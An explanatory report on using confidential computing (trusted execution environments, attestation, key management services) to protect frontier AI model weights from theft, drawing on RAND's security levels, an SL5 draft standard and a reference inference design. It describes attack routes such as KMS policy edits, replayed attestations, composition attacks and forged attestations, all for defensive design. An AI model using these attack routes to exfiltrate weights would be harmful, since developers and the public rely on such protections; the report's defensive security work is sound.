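# Confidential computing as a protection for frontier AI model weights

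## What is confidential computing, and what could it do for model weights?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for keeping data secret while a computer works on it, even from the people who own and administer that computer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group behind the term, restricts it to computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adopts this definition. Banks use the technique to look for fraud across customer records that they aren't allowed to show one another, and hospitals use it to pool patient data for research. AI developers took it up later; the first AI chip to support it shipped in 2023. They are interested in it for their users' privacy and because it might protect their models from theft.

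### What a thief would take

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations that turn an input into an output, and the weights are the numbers those operations use. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using an enormous amount of text and other data, and everything the trained model can do is stored in the weights.

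Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the biggest, Kimi K3, for anyone to download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the usual word for the individual numbers). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. The file would fit on a single two-terabyte drive and take roughly three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

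*Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, says that someone who had copied a closed model's weights would need only two more things to use it, one of which is computing power for inference (running the trained model). RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The hardware is a bigger obstacle than that price suggests, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving Kimi K3, according to the cloud platform Northflank. That requirement would stop most individuals, but not a sizeable company or a government.

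A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but this is a weak barrier. Many engineers need to know it for their work, it is small enough for one person to memorize, and RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Anyone who wants to reproduce a model without stealing it must gather the training data, work out the methods and pay for the training run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief gets the result in one file, and can run it without monitoring or the restrictions that the developer places on its customers. The file may also reveal some of the methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The developer can't take back a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably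 two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

Weights are easier to protect than know-how. Know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and memories, whereas weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. People rarely read the weights, although the machines that run the model must do so constantly. RAND observed that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full set of weights. Customers and most employees only want the model's answers. In principle, a developer could therefore deny nearly everyone access to the weights and still run its business on them.

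### Where ordinary encryption stops

Companies routinely encrypt data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (across a network). The data can stay encrypted in both states because no computer needs to use its contents. To produce each token of a model's answer, however, a chip performs a long series of matrix multiplications involving the user's input and the weights, and it needs their actual values. The server therefore decrypts the weights into its working memory, where they stay in plaintext for as long as the model is loaded. A developer with a popular product will have plaintext copies on many servers at all times.

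On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and the cloud company's administrative tools can all read that memory, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The people who run any of these can read it too, as can an intruder who takes one of them over. Jang writes that as encryption of stored and transmitted data became standard, attackers turned to memory, where the data is unencrypted.

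Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 25.3 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips just to read in a 128-token prompt, with a model 350 times smaller than Kimi K3. Such systems do not necessarily hide the weights either. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the same small model that encrypts only the user's prompt and keeps the weights in plaintext on the server.

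### The trusted execution environment

Some machine has to decrypt the weights, and confidential computing tries to control where this happens. Decryption takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip and its memory that the hardware isolates from the host, which is the rest of the server, including its processor and system software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define a TEE by three properties.

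The first is that the host cannot read its memory. This applies even to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read everything on a normal computer. The hardware can refuse any outside request for the protected region, encrypt whatever leaves the processor for the memory chips, or, as is common, do both. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) writes that the chip generates the encryption key when it starts up and holds it in registers that no software can reach, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor continues to allocate memory but can read only ciphertext from it. It can still observe which addresses the program accesses and when, and some attacks exploit this leak.

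The second property is that the hardware disables debugging inside a TEE. Debugging tools let programmers pause a program, step through it and read its values and counters. A host with these tools could read the program's data despite the closed memory.

The third is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software it is running. As each piece of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the collected fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer has certified. A remote user can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the expected ones to confirm that a genuine chip has loaded the right software. Attestation depends on secrets and circuits that the manufacturer built into the chip, which engineers call the root of trust. Anyone who obtained those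 secrets could sign false statements that pass the checks.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is free of flaws. If the approved software has a flaw that sends the weights to another server, the weights will leak even if the hardware works correctly. Gloria Z adds that a fingerprint taken at start-up does not guarantee that the system stays unchanged, because an attacker could break into it while it is running and alter it. A developer who relies on a TEE must therefore examine the code inside it carefully and keep that code small enough to examine.

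The size of the protected area depends on the type of TEE. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects a single application, and programmers had to write software specially for it and fit it into a limited amount of memory. Two newer designs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect an entire virtual machine with its own operating system. These confidential virtual machines run ordinary software, which is why the large cloud companies were able to turn them into a product. The drawback is that the protected area now includes a whole operating system and any bugs it has.

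The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the administrators and the cloud company's management tools. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), these no longer have to be trusted, at least as far as reading memory goes. The chip, its firmware, its manufacturer and the software inside the TEE still do.

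### A locked file and a key with conditions

Attestation becomes useful for protecting weights when a developer makes it a condition for releasing the decryption key. Suppose a developer stores its encrypted model with a cloud company and keeps the key in a key management service (KMS) that the developer controls. A server at the cloud company starts up, fetches the file and requests the key. The KMS first requires an attestation and checks that a genuine chip signed it and that the fingerprint matches the program the developer approved. If both checks pass, the KMS sends the key in a form that only that TEE can open, and the TEE decrypts the model internally.

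Suppose an administrator at the cloud company changes the program so that it writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The program's fingerprint changes, so the KMS does not release the key. If the administrator copies the stored file instead, the copy is unreadable without the key. Logging in to the server while the model runs doesn't help either, because the host cannot read the memory that holds the weights. All three attacks would work on an ordinary server. The remaining risks depend mostly on who controls the KMS and its rules, and on how far the chip can be trusted.

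### Why the processor alone is not enough

Early TEEs protected the central processor, which was enough for a database or a payment system. But large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. An accelerator has its own memory, outside the processor's control, which holds the weights while the model runs. If only the processor has a TEE, the server decrypts the weights inside the TEE and then passes them in plaintext to the unprotected accelerator. An attacker who can read the accelerator's memory can then copy the weights.

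The protected area must therefore include the accelerator. In the most thorough version, the accelerator has its own TEE and attestation, and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer this, and Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, date the feature's general availability to June 2024. Nvidia has since extended it to later generations. Jang reviewed public documentation around the start of 2026 and found on-chip support only in Nvidia's GPUs, and no hardware memory encryption on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer can attach a chip without on-chip support to a TEE on the processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement is not fully secure.

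When a model needs dozens of accelerators, its weights and intermediate results are spread across all of them, and the connections that constantly carry data between chips need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these connections out of their analysis and treated the accelerator as a single device. Nvidia began to encrypt this traffic only with Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

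### Three parties and two kinds of secret

Three parties have an interest in what happens inside such a system. The model owner, usually the developer, has the weights. The user sends prompts and receives answers. The cloud operator owns the machines and either rents them to the developer, who builds a service on them, or sells access to the model itself, as Amazon does through Bedrock. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. Google, for example, develops frontier models and owns the data centres that run them, so the people to keep out are its own staff and intruders.

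A TEE can hide users' data, the model weights, or both, but the two aims need different designs. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have all built AI services that process users' requests inside TEEs so that the company itself cannot read them. In these services, the user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. When the weights are the secret, the model owner checks the attestation before releasing the key. A system can protect one without protecting the other. A company that serves Kimi K3 has no need to hide the weights, since anyone can download them, but it may well want to hide its customers' prompts. Conversely, a cloud operator could decrypt every prompt and pass it to a TEE whose weights the operator cannot see. This report is about the theft of weights and covers users' privacy only where it affects that.

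### The dispute

Proponents say confidential computing could prevent whole groups of people from reading a model's weights, beginning with the cloud operator's administrators and anyone who hacks their accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for dangerous models it might even exclude the developer's own staff. Jang notes that the technique was one of only two points on which RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among the experts it consulted. Critics reply that developers must still trust the chips, which were designed with other attackers in mind. Gloria Z recounts that the designers set out to stop hostile software, such as that of an administrator with full privileges, and stopping an attacker with tools and physical access to the server is a different problem. The consortium's stated goal is to make reading a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", but an attack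 that makes no sense for a criminal gang might be worthwhile for a state that wants a frontier model. A state may also have influence over the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues warn that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. They add that this would not necessarily open a TEE that is already running, and might only let a fake one join the network. However, a KMS that accepted the fake would send it the key to the weights.

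## Which security frameworks call for it, and at what level?

Most of the frameworks that call for confidential computing build on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorted attackers into five grades and defences into five matching levels, and first calls for confidential computing at level four. Later groups have used the same scale to work out the requirements for level five, which go well beyond what products now on sale can meet.

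### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 people: six national security officials, six prominent security industry figures, 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers listed ways to steal weights, and the experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method, then debated the estimates in workshops. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are rough judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

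Operational capacity (OC) grades describe the resources an attacker can put into a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the defence needed against attackers of the matching grade.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Main new protection for the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic encryption | – |
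| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Strong encryption, with keys in a key management system | – |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | No direct read access, even for authorized staff | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Confidential computing, "when available" | 4 |
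| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Special weight modules or an isolated network | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also includes every measure listed for SL1 to SL3. RAND normally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters, but adjusted the lists after further discussion with the experts. RAND offered the lists as a way to calibrate effort and said explicitly that they are not a standard a company could certify itself against.

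RAND estimated that a top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful of targets that such a state wants most. A defence might therefore stop a state's routine espionage but fail once the state makes a particular model its priority. RAND accordingly defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

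### Why it enters at SL4

The lists for SL1 to SL3 call for encrypting stored weights and controlling who may use them. At SL3, for example, a machine that holds weights may not run less secure applications or share its hardware with another organisation. These measures leave the plaintext weights exposed in the server's memory. RAND accepted that risk because it expected other controls to stop criminals and insiders. At SL4, it no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wants the chips themselves to enforce the protection, as confidential computing does for weights in use.

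The qualifier "when available" reflects the state of the technology in mid-2024. RAND described confidential computing on GPUs as new and possibly not ready for production, but included it because the experts agreed so strongly on its importance. They called it a "strategic next step" that was feasible in the near term, which sounds more urgent than its place on the fourth list suggests. RAND generally advised companies to finish one level before starting the next, but said those in a hurry might need to begin slow work on higher levels early.

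The same experts agreed that confidential computing would help, but not on which attackers it would stop. They were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5 as a whole. Some thought the SL3 list was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### RAND's three conditions

Since a system that hides users' data may do little for the weights, RAND set three conditions for using confidential computing at SL4:

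- The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and exist only there.
- The TEE must run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time did not protect against physical attacks, citing Nvidia's documentation for the H100. Even with the best hardware available in 2024, a developer therefore could not fully meet the SL4 entry for confidential computing.

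Requiring that the key never leave the TEE is stricter than the usual arrangement, in which the developer's key management service (KMS) holds a copy that an intruder in the KMS or a bribed administrator might obtain. It is also less convenient. A popular model runs on many servers, and if each TEE has its own key, the developer needs some other safe way to deliver the weights to all of them. RAND listed copying weights between devices among the unsolved problems of SL5.

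The condition on code is needed because a TEE will run a program even if it leaks the weights. RAND gave examples of how easily this could happen. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an attacker can call it repeatedly until it has returned all of them. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function the caller chooses (the formula that scores a model's output during training). An auditor must therefore consider what a program could reveal over millions of calls as well as in a single call.

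This condition also limits the TEE to inference. Researchers who train a model, adjust it or study its internals need much freer access to the weights, and RAND observed that popular tools for this research expose the weights in full. At SL4, that work has to rely on other protections.

### One layer of four

RAND also specified that a company should have two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the company expects it to hold even when every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company must treat its security as having failed. RAND set these numbers because state attackers have many zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) and are likely to break some defences that look sound.

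By this definition, confidential computing counts as one layer at most, because its parts, including memory isolation, attestation and the conditional release of keys, all depend on the same chip. If an attacker forged that chip's attestations, the developer would need three other layers that still worked.

RAND left the choice of layers to each company's security team, but the rest of the SL4 list includes several candidates. The weights must be in a physically separate, guarded area. Every connection to the outside must pass through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and that limits how much data can leave. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not offer such an area, and ruled out any cloud arrangement without at least a separate room for the developer's machines. Confidential computing therefore does not make ordinary shared cloud servers acceptable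 for running a model at SL4.

### Modules or isolation at SL5

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a network with no connection to the outside world, where removals of data are rare and several people must approve each one. RAND expected companies to use this network for training their models and for research that needs direct access to weights.

The other is a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant box that stores cryptographic keys, such as those that underpin website security, and uses them without revealing them. RAND proposed a version for machine learning that would hold an entire model, so that the weights themselves, not just their decryption key, would exist only inside the device. It would support inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but have no function that outputs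 weights.

At SL4, the developer relies on audited and signed code to keep the weights inside the TEE. In these SL5 modules, the circuits would also enforce the limits, so a flaw in the code would not be enough to release the weights. The modules would also need a state-of-the-art tamperproof enclosure. RAND pointed to FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but warned that meeting it might not be enough and recommended consulting national security agencies.

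RAND considered the modules far more robust than the other approaches in its report, and expected all production models at SL5 to run in them, including those that serve the public. But it knew of no implementation. A large model would need many modules that exchange data quickly, and nobody had worked out how to allow this without creating a way for the weights to leak. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

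### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

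Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product such as a public chatbot. They would put all SL5 work on a network without external connections. Within it, systems that use the weights directly sit in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building. Only tested and signed software runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. RAND presented an isolated network and special hardware as alternatives for storing weights, whereas the task force wants both an isolated network and accelerators with much stronger security.

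Contracts for those accelerators must specify six features:

- a root of trust in the chip, with an identity key from the factory and a key store that the host cannot access
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls and the host cannot override, whatever its privileges
- attestation that a remote party can check without trusting the host
- encryption of all data that travels between accelerators
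- verification that only signed firmware and signed programs run
- tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, and anywhere else that holds sensitive data in plaintext

Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may already control the host server, and specify that data should reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator should block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data, and encrypt the results before restoring that access. Accelerators that work together must also verify one another's identity directly, without relying on the host.

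Signed code is also an incomplete defence, because running a large model involves a long sequence of small operations and the host normally decides their order. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which a compromised host arranges individually approved operations so that together they leak secrets. They suggest two possible defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these do not leak, alone or in combination. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but may be harder for the developer to build. The task force has not settled whether either would work for training and research as well as inference.

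These requirements go further than RAND's three conditions for SL4, particularly on the sequence of operations and on links between chips. Current accelerators do not meet all of these requirements, and chip makers cannot add the missing features to a finished product. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers while new chips are still being designed. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

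### The 2026 priorities ranking

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's priorities by importance. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI is first, confidential computing is fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights is eighth.

The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 experts, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted them to a steeper scale on which a 5 was worth 100 points and a 4 only 10. Confidential computing averaged 42.7 points and the deterrence strategy 46.9. The exact rank means little because, with so few raters, changing one 4 to a 5 would have added at least six points to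 a project's score, more than the gap between fourth place and first.

The level of agreement is more informative. Raters disagreed less about confidential computing than about any of the other 19 projects for which Gekker and colleagues published full scores. It also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of the 20, at 0.02, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance. This score is importance divided by the estimated effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. The low score means that the work is hard and that others are already doing it, but doesn't imply that the finished technology would be poor value to a company that used it.

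In their chapter on confidential computing, Gekker and colleagues call the engineering gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". There is no common way to check attestations from different manufacturers' chips, and companies find it hard to manage keys at scale or to investigate an incident inside a system they have deliberately made unreadable. Gekker and colleagues also want protection to extend to training and fine-tuning, since most current work concerns inference. Two years after RAND called the technology nascent, the experts were still rating a project to make it "production-ready".

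In the chapter on the weight module, Gekker and colleagues argue that confidential computing is not enough against the strongest states, because even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. It would keep the weights in a store that can be written only once, and fixed pathways would prevent them from reaching the part of the chip that handles inputs and outputs. It might be possible to prove mathematically that such a simple design behaves as specified (formal verification), which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

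Gekker and colleagues think the module is probably several years from production, and they report industry estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper protection alone. They aim to keep the performance loss below 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker from training a copycat model on the protected model's answers.

The researchers disclosed that three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a security company that tests and audits AI developers, and that another co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists red-teaming (simulated attacks), auditing, security standards and public-private partnerships as recommendations that could bring Irregular business, but does not list confidential computing. Independent reviewers at RAND checked the paper with these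 financial interests in mind.

A bigger reason for caution is that these documents involve some of the same people. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 agenda. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, wrote *Confidential Inference Systems* with Anthropic, and the SL5 draft acknowledges two Irregular staff members. The documents show that a well-informed circle of specialists has held a consistent view for two years, but they don't independently confirm one another.

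### Company policies

Frontier developers' own safety policies require stronger security as a model's abilities become more dangerous. RAND reviewed such policies in 2024 and found that they often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet set out concrete security measures. It offered its security levels as a blueprint for those measures.

Gekker and colleagues report that version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has since revised, specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. They are less definite about models at Anthropic's AI Safety Level 4 and above, for which they say policies require stronger security, "possibly including confidential computing". For OpenAI, they cite a public call to extend trusted computing to accelerators, which is a research aim and not a condition for releasing a model.

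A company can commit to withstanding a certain attacker or to using confidential computing. The first commitment lets the company choose its own methods, which might not include TEEs at all. The company could meet the second with a system that fails all three of RAND's conditions. An outsider could tell how well a policy protects the weights only if it specified both the attacker and the conditions.

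In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The estimate was informal, as companies do not publish their levels. If it was right, most developers had not yet completed the level below the one at which RAND introduces confidential computing.

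## How does a confidential inference system keep weights encrypted until use?

RAND's conditions for confidential computing at SL4 set out what a system must achieve, but not how to build it. In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a reference design that provides much of the missing engineering detail. Irregular presented it as going beyond the "brief directions" in RAND's report. The design is a general sketch that lists its own risks, and it does not describe any particular company's servers.

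The design has three components. The inference service runs the model inside a TEE. The model provisioning procedure encrypts the finished weights and prepares them for that service. In the build environment, engineers write and package the program that will run in the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

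### From stored file to running model

Engineers often call a TEE an enclave and the software they load into it an enclave image. The image is not encrypted, and anyone who obtains it can inspect its contents, so the developer must not put any keys or any part of the model in it. The image contains a loader that can serve many different models. The loader fetches an encrypted model, obtains the key, decrypts the model and runs it. Its only connection to the outside is a tunnel to the cloud operator's ordinary programs on the host. These programs start the TEE, fetch files for it and forward its messages, but they never need access to the weights or the key in plaintext.

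A KMS is usually not suited to encrypting a whole model. Amazon's, for example, accepts at most 4 kilobytes per request, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Developers therefore use two keys, an arrangement known as envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the data key. With an external KMS, the protocol runs as follows:

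1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, and the KMS wraps that key.
2. The developer puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped key in ordinary cloud storage.
3. A program on the host starts the TEE with the approved image and copies the encrypted files into it.
4. The TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the KMS the wrapped data key and an attestation that includes the public key.
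5. The KMS checks the attestation's signature and compares the fingerprints with its policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads the model.

The TEE's public key has to be part of the signed attestation because the host carries all the messages. If the TEE sent the key separately, an attacker on the host could substitute their own key and read the reply. Changing the key inside the attestation would invalidate the hardware's signature.

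Amazon's KMS already supports this exchange. According to AWS's documentation, when a request includes an attestation, the KMS leaves the plaintext field of its reply empty and returns the data only in a form encrypted to the attested public key. Customers cannot sign the attestation with their own certificate.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar system built around an encrypted model that analyses sample health data. The system runs on a Microsoft cloud server with Intel's TDX and divides step 5 among three services. An Intel service verifies the attestation and issues a token, a key broker checks the token against its policy, and the KMS applies a separate policy before it releases the key. Because the two policies are independent, a careless or malicious change to one may not be enough to release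 the key.

To keep their prototype's setup simple, Bartock and colleagues stored passwords in an unencrypted file, which they warn against in a real system, and turned off the check on the key broker's certificate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe omitting this kind of check as "potentially devastating", since an attacker on the host could then impersonate the KMS and manipulate its exchange with the TEE.

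The KMS must also check that an attestation is recent. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities*, part of its guidance for serving proprietary models on other companies' machines, requires a nonce before the key is released. The nonce is a random number that the verifier chooses and the attestation must include. The security company Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's AI service lacked one when it audited the service before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who extracted a TEE's keys once could have reused its old attestation indefinitely to impersonate it. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed this by tying each attestation to a single connection.

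WhatsApp's system protects users' messages, but the same omission would be serious in a system that protects weights. An attacker who had broken into one TEE could keep requesting data keys long after the operator shut that TEE down. Since the same loader can serve many models, these might include keys for models trained after the break-in.

### Encrypting one terabyte

A model with 2 trillion parameters at four bits each occupies one terabyte. A developer would probably encrypt it with AES-GCM, which AWS calls the most widely used encryption algorithm. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short value used to detect changes to the ciphertext.

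The algorithm cannot encrypt a file of this size in one operation. It divides the data into 16-byte blocks, numbers them with a 32-bit counter and uses each number to generate a block of apparently random bits, which it combines with the data. If the counter ran out and started again, the same random bits would hide two different blocks. An attacker could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the random bits and learn how the underlying blocks differ. NIST therefore limits a single encryption to 2^39 − 256 bits, a figure that Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, cites to correct a small error in an internet standard. In bytes, the limit is:

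(2^39 − 256) / 8 = 2^36 − 32 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 64 GiB

One terabyte is 14.55 times this limit, so the developer must encrypt the file in at least 15 pieces. Each piece needs its own initialization vector, a number that must never repeat with the same key.

In practice, the pieces are usually much smaller. Amazon's encryption software splits files into 4-kilobyte frames by default, which would give about 244 million frames for this model. Each frame has its own tag, so the TEE can check it on arrival without holding tens of gigabytes of unverified data. The frame's number is part of its initialization vector, so the check would also fail if an attacker reordered the frames.

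Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that developers are more likely to exceed a cipher's limits with model weights than in other uses of encryption, because the weights are so large. If the initialization vectors are random, NIST's rules require a new key after about 4.3 billion encryptions, because the chance of repeating a vector becomes too high. With 4-kilobyte pieces, one key would reach that limit after encrypting this model 17 times, which could happen quickly if the developer encrypted every new version with the same key. Amazon's software avoids the problem by numbering the frames and deriving a new key for each file.

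Encryption allows the developer to keep the file in less secure storage, but a thief could still copy the ciphertext and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. The delivery of the data key in step 5 may be easier to break than the encryption of the file itself. In 2025, the only algorithm AWS listed for delivering the key was a form of RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could defeat. The thief would also need a recording of the message containing the key, and would have to break the encrypted connection that carried it. The model might be obsolete by then, so the attack is more worrying for models whose abilities would still be dangerous many years later.

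### Where to put the key management service

Anyone who can get the KMS to unwrap the data key can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights without attacking a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud operator's own key management service (KMS), which may already be able to check attestations. However, an administrator of the developer's cloud account can change the KMS policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who steals an AWS administrator's login. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up the KMS key that protects them, and gains permission to decrypt them with a simple edit to the policy. Attestation offers no protection here because the new policy no longer requires it. Amazon's logs can record the requests, but the developer may not read them until after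 the weights have been stolen.

The cloud operator also has physical and network access to its own key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that the operator could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. If the developer wants to keep the weights from the cloud company, using that service undermines this aim.

A developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, either in its own building or with another cloud company. An attacker then can't change the policy just by stealing an account at the company that serves the model. But the developer has to build a secure KMS, protect its connection across the internet and write code that verifies attestations correctly. A mistake in that code could let a malicious program pass as the approved one.

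Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the protection when they write that this option "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". The policy is still software, and their own list of risks includes a bribed or hacked employee who has permission to edit it. The developer now has to trust its own administrators instead of the cloud company's. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes a compromised key-release administrator from the threats that confidential computing protects against.

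The last option is to keep the key inside the TEE that runs the model. The TEE generates the key, which never leaves it, so no administrator holds a copy. If the rules for using the key are part of the approved program, nobody can change them without changing the program's fingerprint. RAND's SL4 condition requires that the key originate inside the TEE and exist only there, which rules out an external KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the condition effectively requires this arrangement.

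Keeping the key only in a TEE's memory is the hardest option to operate, because some types of TEE have no permanent storage and lose the key when they stop. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that never shuts down, but say that this adds complications. After a power failure, the encrypted weights would be unreadable and the developer would need another copy of the model, which would also need protection. RAND accepts this kind of loss at SL5, where it calls for keys that nobody can recover.

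For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a TEE needs to load the weights. An attacker who had stolen valid credentials could not use them while the KMS was offline. This would suit a model that runs on a few servers and rarely restarts. A popular service that starts new servers throughout the day would have to connect the KMS so often that it would gain little protection.

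### Two ways to include the accelerators

Step 6 is more complicated for a large model because the weights have to be moved from the processor to the accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

The safer design uses accelerators with native support for confidential computing, which have their own TEE. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can obtain the data key. The processor passes on ciphertext it cannot read, so the software on the host doesn't need a TEE. In the other version, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them across. The weights are then in plaintext in two places, and the developer has to trust two chips, often from different manufacturers.

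Nvidia's reference architecture uses two TEEs, one in an AMD or Intel processor and one in an Nvidia GPU running in confidential mode (*Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*). The software company Red Hat is working on a similar open-source system with a project called Tinfoil. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the developer encrypts the weights and packages them as a container image, a standard format for distributing cloud software. The processor's TEE decrypts the image after attestation and encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls close off from the host.

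With two TEEs, the KMS needs evidence about both chips. If it checked only the processor, it could release the key to a genuine TEE that was about to send the weights to a GPU with its protections switched off. Nvidia therefore requires fresh attestation of the processor, the GPU, the firmware, the software image and its launch settings. If any of these does not match the policy, the system must withhold the key.

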